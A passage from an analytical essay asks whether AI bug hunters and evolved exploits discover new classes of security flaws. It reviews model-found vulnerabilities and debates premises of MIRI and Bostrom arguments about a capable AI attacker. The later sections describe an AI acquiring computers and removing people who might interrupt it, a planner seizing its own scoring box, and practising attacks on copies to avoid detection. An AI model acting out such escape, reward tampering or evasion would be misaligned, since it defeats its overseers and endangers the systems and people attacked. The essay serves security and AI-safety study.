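His announcement, *CVE-2023-20593* (2023), calls the flaw a use-after-free, a standard software error that the *Super Mario World* players also exploited, and adds "Yes, you read that right". Programmers had known this class for decades but didn't expect to find it in a processor. Whether the flaw counts as new depends on who was responsible for checking. A software engineer would have recognised the mistake at once, but a hardware engineer with a list of known processor flaws might not have found it on the list. Of all these searches, this one relied least on a prior description of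 the flaw, yet it still found a known class in an unexpected place.

### What a success check can register

Even with the same inputs, whether a search finds a flaw can depend on what it checks for. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read past the end of a block of memory. Such a read usually doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes can trigger the flaw repeatedly without recording it. In 2015, a year after people had found Heartbleed, the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a standard fuzzer combined with a detector for bad memory accesses could find it within hours.

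That detector misses other types of flaw. In 2021 a researcher at Alibaba reported Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. If an attacker got a certain kind of text into the log, the program would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. This caused no memory error, because the program was using a feature its developers had built on purpose. Within days of the public disclosure, Google and a partner added a check for this behaviour to their fuzzing service. Security researchers had described the underlying trick at a conference in 2016, but until somebody wrote the check, the fuzzers could not flag it as a failure.

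Each of the searches described above has a similar limit.

| Search | Success check | A flaw that the check would not register |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software fuzzing | Crashes and memory errors | Log4Shell, in which the program followed its instructions |
| Lowe's model checker | Bob completes a session with Alice when she never started one | A delay in Bob's replies that reveals a secret |
| Geneva in 2021 | Many bytes of content received for each byte sent | A short reply that contains someone's password |
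| Osiris | A difference in timing | Zenbleed, if the wrong data arrive at the normal speed |
| Ormandy's fuzzer | Different final values | Spectre, which leaves all the final values correct |

The last two rows show that even a general check has gaps. Ormandy's comparison covers every flaw that gives a wrong answer, including ones nobody has thought of. But Spectre gives the right answer and leaks the secret through timing, so his fuzzer could not have found it unless someone had first decided to count timing as an output.

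An attacker can get around some of this by checking for the final goal. For example, the attacker could put a secret in one program's memory and reward a search whenever another program reports it correctly, as AutoCAT does for caches. That check would detect Spectre, Zenbleed and Rowhammer attacks that leak data, as well as methods nobody has invented yet, and a security engineer could have written it decades ago. The difficulty is that a half-finished exploit earns no reward, as in *Super Mario World*, so the search gets no feedback on partial progress. Checks that reward partial progress usually depend on an idea of what progress looks like, as Osiris's template does, and that idea tends to come from a known attack class. Ormandy's use of the processor's counters partly avoids this problem, because it rewards unusual internal activity without specifying what the activity should lead to.

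Rowhammer shows that a search with a suitable check can still miss an attack if it never tries the right inputs. Memory-testing programs write a pattern, read it back and report any changed bits, so they could have detected a Rowhammer error long before 2014, but they didn't open and close the same row often enough to cause one. Mutlu reports that developers of memory tests added this repeated opening and closing as soon as the 2014 paper came out.

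Automated search became much more useful once people knew what to vary. Memory makers built defences into a new generation of chips, which they described as free of Rowhammer. In 2020 Mutlu and colleagues refuted the claim with TRRespass, a fuzzer that tries different patterns of rows and checks for flipped bits. It found patterns that could overwhelm the defences by opening many rows in turn. In 2023 Mutlu's group reported RowPress, a second way that reading one row of DRAM can corrupt another, which people again discovered by studying how memory chips fail.

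## What language-model bug hunters have found so far

Geneva, Osiris and Ormandy's fuzzer could vary only what their makers had specified. A language model can read a program's source code, pick out places where it might fail and write tests for them, so it can try a much wider range of things. Such models have found thousands of previously unknown flaws since 2024, and in several incidents in 2026 AI agents reached real organisations' systems. Nearly all the flaws whose details are public belong to classes that people had already described.

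### How a language model searches

Google Project Zero (2024) describes an early find by Big Sleep, an agent built on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that nobody had fixed. The agent identified, in vague terms, a possible problem with how SQLite handles certain search conditions. Its first test failed because the test needed an extension that wasn't available. The agent then looked for a built-in substitute and wrote another test, which crashed the program.

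The bug that caused the crash was only loosely related to the change. SQLite identifies a table's columns by number and uses −1 for the row's own identifier. One function treated −1 as an ordinary column number and wrote just before the start of a block of memory, an error closely related to a buffer overflow.

The team then looked for the same bug with a standard fuzzer, which hadn't found it after 150 processor-hours. The fuzzer favours inputs that reach new parts of the code, which helped little with this bug. The agent didn't need that guidance because it could read the code and work out what a promising test should contain. Like the speedrunners with their disassembled code, a language model can pursue a half-finished exploit because it can partly predict where the exploit will lead.

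That notion comes largely from human writing, which strongly biases where the model looks. Big Sleep often went straight to one built-in SQLite table without checking which tables existed, apparently because it remembered that table from its training. The team had also chosen a task that starts from a known bug, reasoning that "there is probably another similar one somewhere". Such a search will mostly find new instances of known classes. Even without that starting point, a model trained on security advisories and catalogues has read about thousands of flaws, all in classes that people had already thought of.

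A reader commenting on Schneier's security blog post *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) argued that directed search is more efficient at finding new instances of known kinds of flaw, while purely random fuzzing can find a new kind. Big Sleep fits the claim about directed search well, but the claim about fuzzing has less support because most fuzzers report only familiar kinds of crash.

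Reinforcement learning may pull a model away from its prior. Developers train models on tasks with automatic checks, and the reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have thought of the solution. In one common form of this training, the model's score is the reward minus a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If the original model would try an approach with probability P₀, and the approach earns a reward R, the ideal trained model tries it with a probability proportional to

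P₀ × e^(R/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.1, that one strange trick earns a reward of 1, and that everything else earns nothing. Training then multiplies the odds of the trick by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A trick that the original model would try once in a million attempts now turns up in about 2% of them. But a trick that it would try once in a trillion attempts still turns up only once in 45 million, and training would probably never have come across it to reward it.

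Reinforcement learning can make a rare idea common, but it has trouble doing this with ideas the model almost never produces. This limit is less strict in practice, because some developers relax the penalty and one rewarded idea can lead to another.

Little has been published on how far this could go for bug hunting. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and that these skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A model that had spent millions of trials attacking one type of system, as the Q\*bert agent did with its game, might search quite differently.

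### The Firefox bugs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried an early version of Mythos Preview in 2026 and published the results that April in *The zero-days are numbered*. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already led to 22 security fixes, and Mythos Preview led to 271 in a single release, Firefox 150.

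Mozilla says it has found no category of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. It also says it hasn't seen any bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". It rejects the prediction that future models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability, arguing that software like Firefox isn't arbitrarily complex because people design it in modules so that they can reason about whether it is correct. Mozilla concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all.

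Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, software may become too hard for people to understand, and its bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. It therefore wants people to keep critical software understandable.

Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* released 12 of the bug reports. Five describe a use-after-free, the class of bug that also appeared in *Super Mario World* and Zenbleed. The table shows some of the variety among the bugs, with the closest known class for each.

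| What goes wrong | Closest known class |
|---|---|
| A web page adds more than 65,535 rows to a table, and the number no longer fits in 16 bits | Integer overflow |
| A 20-year-old feature discards a lookup table while another part of the code is still using it | Use-after-free |
| A malicious server's reply makes Firefox read past the end of a block of memory | Out-of-bounds read |
| A special number passes for a reference to an object | Type confusion |
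| A restricted process can send any image to a more trusted process to decode | Misplaced trust in input |

The special number is not-a-number, which also appears in Feldt's account of his aircraft simulator. Firefox's JavaScript engine stores decimal numbers and references to objects in the same 64-bit format, and marks the references with bit patterns that would otherwise mean not-a-number. An attacker who controlled one process could send a carefully chosen not-a-number to a more trusted process, which would treat it as an object.

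Mozilla's logs also show what the models tried without success. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes. Human researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, the restricted process that runs a website's code, by altering prototypes in a trusted process. Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. The models tried this kind of escape many times, and the frozen prototypes stopped them without anyone having to predict each attempt.

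Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many were probably minor, because only three of the published CVE numbers, which label known vulnerabilities, credited Claude. According to the follow-up post, those three belong to separate bugs that Anthropic had reported earlier. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, including the 271, under a few shared CVE numbers.

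Mozilla gives a bug a high rating for symptoms such as a use-after-free reported by AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects bad memory accesses, even if nobody has built a working attack. It assumes that an attacker with enough time might be able to exploit any such bug.

### Whether people could have found them

Mozilla made its judgement after seeing the bugs, and a 20-year-old mistake can look easy to find once a short test case exposes it. Nobody seems to have run a fairer test, which would give elite researchers the same files and a fixed amount of time without telling them what the model had found.

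The judgement is also about what people could find, whereas premise 4 is about what human attackers do find. Skilled people had attacked Firefox for decades, and these bugs were still there. Even if people could have found every one of them, this gives premise 4 some support for individual bugs. It also makes Firefox's record of surviving human attack look less reassuring, even without a new class of bug.

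A bug that a person could have found may still be a new kind of flaw, as Spectre and Rowhammer were when people found them. The 12 published reports are better evidence of whether the bugs are new in kind than Mozilla's general statement, because readers can compare the reports with known classes of flaw. Mozilla calls its selection somewhat arbitrary, so the other bugs could be different. But over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and they would have had a good chance of noticing something very strange.

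The argument from modular design is weaker. Dividing a program into parts helps people check its logic, but every part still depends on assumptions about the layers beneath it. Spectre, for example, worked even when the browser's modules did what their programmers intended. Modules can also interact in unplanned ways. One published Firefox bug, which was 15 years old, required a precise combination of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser.

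Mozilla's success check also tilted the search towards flaws with a clear symptom. Mozilla essentially told the model that a certain part of the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case for it. That works very well for memory errors, which AddressSanitizer can confirm, but a secret leaked through the timing of an operation would produce no such error. The image-decoding bug shows that the model could still sometimes find problems that require judgement about which inputs to trust.

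### Known classes in other software

Anthropic made similar choices in its own tests. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program and asked it to do little more than find a vulnerability. They had each copy of the model concentrate on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs. They mainly looked for memory errors, partly because critical software is often written in languages that allow them and partly because AddressSanitizer makes them easy to verify. The fact that most of the bugs they found were memory errors therefore doesn't show that the model can't find other kinds.

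The oldest bug they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send, and the numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting them as 32-bit integers:

a comes before b if a − b is negative

This works if the numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as they are in normal traffic. But OpenBSD didn't check the range of one number from the other computer. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 + 2³¹, and OpenBSD compares it with 1,000 and 5,000. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 2³¹, which is just too large for the format and comes out negative, so the number seems to come before 1,000. Subtracting 5,000 leaves a smaller result that fits and is positive, so the number also seems to come after 5,000. The programmers had assumed that no number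 could do both, and when one did, OpenBSD wrote to an invalid address and crashed.

This bug combines a missing range check, an integer overflow and the use of an empty reference. MITRE's catalogue covers all three, and the model's achievement was finding that they could be combined. The thousand runs that produced this bug and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

A bug in the video library FFmpeg resembles the one Big Sleep found in SQLite. FFmpeg used the value 65,535, the 16-bit form of −1, to mark parts of a picture that didn't yet belong to any section. A video with enough sections could give one of them that same number, which FFmpeg would then mistake for the marker. SQLite had made the opposite mistake, treating a marker as an ordinary number. This kind of confusion was old, but Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed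 the FFmpeg bug since 2010.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its models' findings. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 629 of them. The dashboard labels each of its 95 public CVE records by kind of flaw. Of these, 45 are writes outside a block of memory, 5 are reads outside one and 15 are use-after-frees. The rest include database injection, faulty certificate checks and ways around a login. Only one has the label "other", and its description is "Stack-buffer-overflow in libreoffice".

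A familiar label can hide a new kind of bug, as when Ormandy filed a processor flaw under use-after-free. The 95 records are also a small part of the total, because Anthropic withholds details until the disclosure period ends. Still, the published records contain very little evidence of a new class of bug.

NOVA, an automated system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, read the code of 3,915 projects and returned 14,090 findings, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Only 4% were memory and calculation errors, compared with about two-thirds of Anthropic's public records. Most of the others were flaws that don't cause a crash, such as checking who a user is but not what that user may do.

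The contrast probably has more to do with the targets and the success checks than with the models. Many of NOVA's findings were in code written in languages such as Java and Python, where memory errors are much rarer. These results show that a model can find flaws that ordinary fuzzers miss, but access-control failures are among the oldest problems in computer security. The company hadn't named any affected project, so outsiders couldn't check its figures.

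DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for automated bug hunters that ended in August 2025. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues analysed the contest in *SoK* (2026), a different paper from the *SoK* on Spectre. The planted flaws covered 34 of the types in MITRE's catalogue, and the organisers had modelled most of them on past vulnerabilities. Finding them therefore doesn't show whether the systems could find a class of flaw that nobody had imagined. Four of the seven teams also gave their models guidance taken from the catalogue.

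The contest does show what language models add to fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers under good conditions and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that these fuzzers had missed. These were known kinds of flaw in places that fuzzers have trouble reaching. Some could be reached only with a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or with data that made sense after the program decompressed it. Random changes nearly always break such inputs, but a model can read the code and write a small program that produces a valid one.

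The models also got much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic gave two of its models flaws that had already been found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's greatest concern was Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI's outside assessment, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, calls the model a major advance in exploit development.

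Layered defences still stopped some attempts. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them remotely. It did gain full control from an ordinary user's account, sometimes by combining up to four flaws.

### Claims of a new attack class

The most explicit claim of a new class concerns an attack that Google made public in May 2026. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that a criminal group had planned to use a flaw in a popular administration tool to get past two-factor authentication. The flaw was a hard-coded assumption about whom to trust, which contradicted the tool's own login rules. Google's researchers inferred from the attack program's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score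 that the criminals had used AI.

*A First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Detected in the Wild*, from the security company Cognyte, says this case reveals "semantic logic flaws as a new vulnerability class". The answers to the three questions don't support this. The tool's developers failed to foresee the flaw, but web security specialists have warned about trust assumptions and login bypasses for decades. The flaw was in the implementation, because the code contradicted a rule the tool was meant to enforce. MITRE's catalogue has had a category for business logic errors for more than a decade. A machine's ability to search for such flaws efficiently may be new. But the signs of AI in the attack program don't prove that AI found the flaw, since the criminals could have found it themselves and used a model to write the code.

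PHP2Shell is a set of flaws in how the programming language PHP handles memory. Freedom Bunker's *AI Discovers Critical Security Flaw Affecting Technology Behind 70% Of All Websites* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, credits the discovery to Ryan Austin of the security company Calif, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaws had existed for years, but researchers had thought them extremely difficult to exploit. Austin showed that an attacker could use them to take over some servers in seconds.

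Experts had misjudged the difficulty, as they did with the mail program's integer overflow in 2005. Ami Luttwak of Wiz, a security company whose researchers helped repair the flaw, suggested that without AI it might have stayed hidden indefinitely because it was so complex. Mozilla's judgement about Firefox was nearly the opposite, though both opinions were formed after the discoveries.

Calif also used OpenAI's Codex to find the HTTP/2 Bomb, an attack on a standard way of delivering web pages. According to Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades*, the attack combines techniques about a decade old that human researchers had never put together. Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, concludes that AI doesn't have to invent new categories of flaw to be dangerous. In November 2026 Calif announced a serious flaw in Java that it had found with another OpenAI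 model, GPT-6 Cyber. Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java* describes how much access the flaw could give an attacker but not how it works, so readers can't classify the flaw from that account.

In at least one case, human attackers had found the flaw first. In 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped identify another flaw in SQLite just before attackers could use it. Google believed that only those attackers had known about the flaw. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* describes it as an integer overflow that could make SQLite read past the end of an array.

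Some experts see a different bias in what the models find. In Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say*, which carries Reuters interviews, Daniel Stenberg of the file-transfer tool curl argues that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard for attackers to use. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* examined 185 AI-discovered vulnerabilities and reports that their mix of classes differs from the mix attackers exploit most. But attackers had already used four of the 185, or about 2%, compared with 0.5% of all vulnerabilities published in 2026. Four is too few to establish a trend, and the mix, though unusual, is made up of known classes.

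As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a convincing case of a language model discovering a new attack class. AI companies and security firms would have every reason to announce one, so their silence is some evidence that it hasn't happened. However, most of the reported flaws are still secret, and specialists may take years to recognise that an odd bug belongs to a new class. Most of these searches also gave a model source code and asked it to find a flaw there. Spectre and Rowhammer came from the hardware, so such a search would have had little chance of discovering either.

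## Whether the evidence carries over to a capable AI attacker

Premise 5 is that a capable AI attacker would resemble the optimizers in the respects that matter. Today's language models are a poor test of this premise, because a more capable system might search quite differently. Most people who make the argument have such a system in mind, though they rely on the evolved exploits to different degrees.

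### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, to set out much of the theory behind the argument. *Rich domain* defines a domain as "rich" relative to our intelligence if it has too many irregular strategies for us to find all the best ones, and if its known rules don't let us easily prove that some outcome is impossible. The internet is rich in this sense, but noughts and crosses on paper isn't, because anyone can learn to play it perfectly.

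*Real is rich* adds that almost every real-world problem is rich, because things affect one another in so many ways. Someone who wants to win a real game of chess could bribe the opponent with candy, swap the pieces while nobody is looking, or turn a badly designed circuit into a radio and get help from the internet. To make "almost every" precise, the page adopts the working assumption, not based on measurement, that any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being "cognitively uncontainable", unless its options are about as limited as reporting which mathematical statements have proofs.

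In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if we can't hold its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it won't tip the board over. A strongly uncontainable agent knows facts that we don't, and wins with strategies we wouldn't recognise as winning even if we saw them in advance. People in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them.

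According to Yudkowsky, an agent can be unpredictable because it is smarter than we are, or because it searches a part of the space that people handle badly, even if it is less competent overall. He thinks most stories of surprising algorithms are of the second kind. GenProg and Sims's creatures surprised people by being different, not by being smart. A capable AI trained on human writing would be much smarter than GenProg but probably less alien in what it tries. This matters for premise 5 because the exploits are evidence about a kind of unpredictability that the AI attacker may have less of.

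The chess example has another weakness as evidence for new failure classes. Its list of tricks is long, but most of them are familiar kinds of cheating, and a person wrote the list. A domain can have too many strategies to check one by one and still have few kinds that nobody has described.

*Unforeseen maximum* explains how a designer can miss a strategy. Suppose the designer gives an AI the score U because the best option he can think of, X, is a good one. There may be another option, X′, that he hasn't thought of, with

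U(X′) > U(X)

and X′ may be terrible. The example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for getting better at compressing what it senses. He expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better to build devices that encrypt long strings of ones or zeros and then reveal the key, since a string that looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that people miss such options because they look for plans that are both normal and attractive. That is a plausible account of a human search prior, but a person in the audience found this flaw, so it doesn't show that people can't find them.

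### What the evolved radio is supposed to show

Bostrom (2014) discusses evolved hardware in a chapter of *Superintelligence* on whether people could build a superintelligence as a tool, like a spreadsheet. A programmer might specify a formal test of success and leave the software to search for a solution that passes. Bostrom thinks the solution might pass the test in a way nobody wanted, or the software might find a strange plan for the search itself, such as acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it.

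He then describes Thompson's circuit, the evolved radio and an experiment on flour beetles as examples of strange solutions. Biologists bred the beetles for small populations. The beetles became less fertile and took longer to develop, as one might hope, but they also ate each other more.

Bostrom writes that such searches are too weak to find a plan for taking over the world, which would probably require a picture of the world about as rich as a normal adult's. More computing power wouldn't fix this, because the number of possible plans grows too fast for brute force. The circuits show only that a search can pass a test in an unexpected way. Bostrom expects the danger to come from general intelligence rather than from searches like these.

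Bostrom also overstates the radio story a little. Bird and Layzell did not count the runs that probably produced radios as successes, because the signals were too weak, but he calls the radio the search's "successful solution". Other circuits needed the tiny current that flowed through an oscilloscope connected to them. Bostrom writes that they "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them, which makes them sound aware of being watched. The radio circuits got a good score on a two-millisecond test without doing an oscillator's job, but a magazine article, How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, goes further than Bostrom and describes the radio's output as more or less indistinguishable from that of an engineer's oscillator.

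Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argues in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that no amount of testing on a virtual circuit board would have revealed the problem with the radio. The researchers would have included only the features they thought relevant, and so would have left out the tracks' ability to pick up radio signals. Soares expects this to be "a much larger problem" with searches that are smarter than people. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein write that a superintelligent machine's plans might make the radio "look trite". They conclude that designers need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well, in addition to tests.

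The point about virtual boards is sound, and the later experience with robot simulators supports it. The claim of "much larger" is less well supported. A more capable search can reach more of the effects that designers leave out, but it also needs them less, because it can reach more of its goals by ordinary means. For example, criminals who can buy a stolen password seldom use Rowhammer.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) takes its examples of strange attacks from human security research. The chapter on how an AI would defeat humanity includes an imaginary quiz show with a question about whether a superintelligence could steal an encryption key by pointing a video camera at a computer's power light. People have already done something very similar. A phone's power consumption varies slightly as it uses a key, and this made the power light flicker on a speaker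 connected to the same USB hub. An iPhone 13 camera filming at 60 frames a second records each frame line by line, so it can measure a light far more than 60 times a second. The researchers recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8, though the phone had to keep signing messages for about an hour.

Another quiz question is about a computer with its Wi-Fi hardware, speakers and microphones removed. It can still transmit by reading its memory at the right rate, which makes the memory emit radio signals that a nearby phone can receive. This technique resembles the evolved radio more closely than anything a language model has found, but people devised it.

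The book's general claim is that the less we understand something, the more an intelligent opponent can use it to attack us in ways we didn't know were possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare us to Aztecs who had never seen a gun. They suggest that an AI might discover "reasoning illusions" that make people think badly in predictable ways, as optical illusions make them see badly, but they say only "Maybe, maybe not" about whether such illusions exist. They say their argument doesn't depend on these illusions, because a superintelligence could win with methods that science already understands. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if every evolved exploit belonged to a known class.

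On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that the book uses human evolution as an analogy for how an AI's goals can go wrong, as when people evolved a taste for sugar that no longer serves them well. *The Selfish Machine* criticises a different argument from evolution, by Dan Hendrycks, about whether AI systems would become selfish. Neither argument has much to do with whether a search finds flaws that people miss.

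### What critics dispute

Published critics seem to have focused more on the larger case for AI catastrophe than on the evolved exploits. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because they don't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, objects to many of Yudkowsky's specific arguments.

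Häggström (2015) reports an argument about search from the computer scientist Thore Husfeldt. Husfeldt accepts that a program far more intelligent than people exists somewhere in the "Library of Turing", an imaginary collection of all possible programs. But nearly everything in the library is gibberish, and he denies that a mindless search is a realistic way to find the program. He is criticizing Bostrom's account of how superintelligence might arise, but the same reasoning applies to exploits, because the existence of a flaw somewhere in a rich domain doesn't mean that a person or a program can find it.

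### Practising on a copy

Blind search needs many trials, and live systems notice failures. If each attempt has a chance q of alerting somebody, the chance that n attempts all go unnoticed is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Thompson's search made about 250,000 measurements. If q were one in 100,000, the chance of that many attempts all going unnoticed would be about 8%, and if q were one in 10,000, it would be about one in 70 billion. An attacker who had to learn everything on the live target would almost certainly be caught, or find that someone had repaired the system in the meantime.

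But the attacker may be able to practise on a copy. Anyone can download Firefox or OpenBSD and attack it in private as often as they like, which is how most of the recent bug hunters worked. For widely distributed software, the number of trials is therefore limited mainly by cost.

Soares's point about the virtual circuit board applies to attackers as much as to designers, which limits this reply. A copy can reveal only the flaws it shares with the original. Copies of software can be exact, but two chips of the same model differ slightly, and Whitley and colleagues' evolved oscillator produced no measurable output on two of the three other chips they tried. A company's staff, alarms and private settings are even harder to copy. In his review of the 2025 book, Adler similarly observes that spacecraft builders can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft arrives. He describes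 this as a difficulty for people trying to control an AI, but an AI attacking a unique target would face it too.

### Targets that nobody hardened

Nobody had tried to secure Sims's simulator or the students' noughts-and-crosses programs against an opponent. Finding a hole in them is therefore weak evidence about a bank's servers, where people have spent years removing flaws. This is a serious objection to relying on the older cases alone. The usual reply is that hardening removes the kinds of flaw people know about, so a hardened system may be just as exposed to flaws of other kinds.

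The strength of this reply depends on the kind of hardening. Fixing a list of known flaws gives little protection against anything else. But a team can also restrict what a system can do, as Mozilla did when it froze the prototypes in Firefox, which can stop attacks that nobody has listed. Mozilla's argument that modular software has a finite supply of bugs relies on such restrictions.

*AI safety mindset*, another Arbital page, gives the example of the German Enigma machine, which scrambled each letter by passing it through a set of wheels. In 1926 its designers added a reflector that sent the letter back through the wheels. This made the machine more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could ever be encrypted as itself, which helped codebreakers. Cryptographers now prefer ciphers simple enough to analyse mathematically. Such an analysis can cover attacks that nobody has thought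 of, as long as they stay within its assumptions. Side channels fall outside those assumptions because they attack the device that runs the cipher.

The same page praises OpenBSD's developers for treating every crash as a security flaw, however unusual the cause. This rule doesn't depend on a list of classes either, but it helps only after somebody has seen the crash. The OpenBSD bug that Anthropic's model found could crash the system, yet it had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

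### Exploits that work only sometimes

Many of the exploits were unreliable. The Q\*bert agent, for example, got a low score in 22 of 30 games. An engineer would reject a product that unreliable, but an attacker may need only one success. If each try had an independent 8 in 30 chance of success, five tries would give a 79% chance of at least one success.

This depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. If an exploit fails because of random timing, the attacker can try again. But if it fails because the target differs from the copy the attacker practised on, it will fail every time, and each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice. Fragile exploits therefore suit a patient attacker whose failures look harmless, like a program occasionally crashing for no obvious reason.

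A blind search can produce robust results if its score rewards robustness. MIT Technology Review describes a corkscrew-shaped antenna that an evolutionary algorithm designed for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which looked unlike anything a radio engineer would build. Jason Lohn, who led the work, expected at least one of his team's designs to fly in space. The antenna had to work there, whereas Layzell's circuits didn't have to work with the soldering iron unplugged. An attacker can choose the score for its own search. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to overengineer its technology so that it works despite any remaining uncertainty.

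### Planning and blind search

A capable AI attacker would make plans, but the optimizers in the famous cases didn't. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* reports that people in technical AI safety call evolution a dumb and slow algorithm and ask why anyone would choose it over a more sophisticated one. The post accepts this description but adds that evolution is a physical process that isn't confined to the code inside a computer. This applies to the experiments on real chips, where the search could use any behavior of the hardware, but not to an ordinary language model reading source code.

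Understanding can widen a search, as it did for the speedrunners and Big Sleep, by showing which half-finished exploits are worth pursuing.

But understanding can also narrow a search, because an attacker who knows how a system is supposed to work may skip inputs that make no sense. Thompson's circuit depended on gate loops that a trained engineer would have avoided. When Mozilla's models tried to escape the browser's sandbox, they kept returning to a method that human researchers had already used. So far, the evidence is consistent with language models searching further than fuzzers but mostly using familiar methods.

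But a planner needn't have human habits. Soares describes an idealised planner faced with a sealed box that gives out scores. It treats every possible program, up to some size, as a guess about how the box works, and discards the guesses that don't fit what it has seen. It then takes the actions that the remaining guesses predict will score best. It uses only the guesses' predictions, not their inner workings, so how the score comes about makes no difference to it. If the box can be opened, the best plan is probably to open it and make it give the highest score forever. This planner has foresight but, like the optimizers, takes no account of what the designers intended. It would need an impossibly large computer, so it shows only that the combination is possible in principle.

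A more practical way to combine them is for an AI attacker to write a fuzzer, choose what it should vary, and run it on a copy of the target, much as AlphaEvolve mostly wrote programs that were search methods. The attacker would supply the judgement and leave the strange inputs to the fuzzer. I think this is the best case for premise 5, because the attacker doesn't have to resemble a blind search to use one. But Ormandy found Zenbleed the same way, designing the search himself. The AI's advantage would be the number of such searches it could design and run, unless it also designed them in ways no person would.

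### When defenders run the same search

A system's makers can do anything to a copy of it that an attacker can, and they can do it first. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that the AI company XBOW reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies receive reports of flaws in their products, after submitting over 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months. Defenders also have advantages attackers usually lack, such as the source code of private systems and permission to make as many attempts as they like.

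Defenders still have to recognise the flaws a search finds and repair them. A search can trigger a flaw that its success check doesn't detect, as happened with Heartbleed. Repairs also take time. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them.

Defenders also have to find every flaw, and an attacker needs only one. Suppose that a system has 20 usable flaws, and that the defender's search and the attacker's search each find any given flaw with a probability of 0.7. If the two searches are independent, the chance that a particular flaw escapes the defender but not the attacker is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 20 flaws is

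1 − 0.79²⁰ ≈ 99%

If the attacker's and defender's searches find exactly the same flaws, and the defender searches first and repairs everything, the attacker finds nothing. A defender therefore benefits from using the attacker's methods, or very similar ones. An equally powerful search that works differently misses different flaws. This is a problem if the attacker is non-human and nobody knows its methods.

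### How much a clean test should reassure a defender

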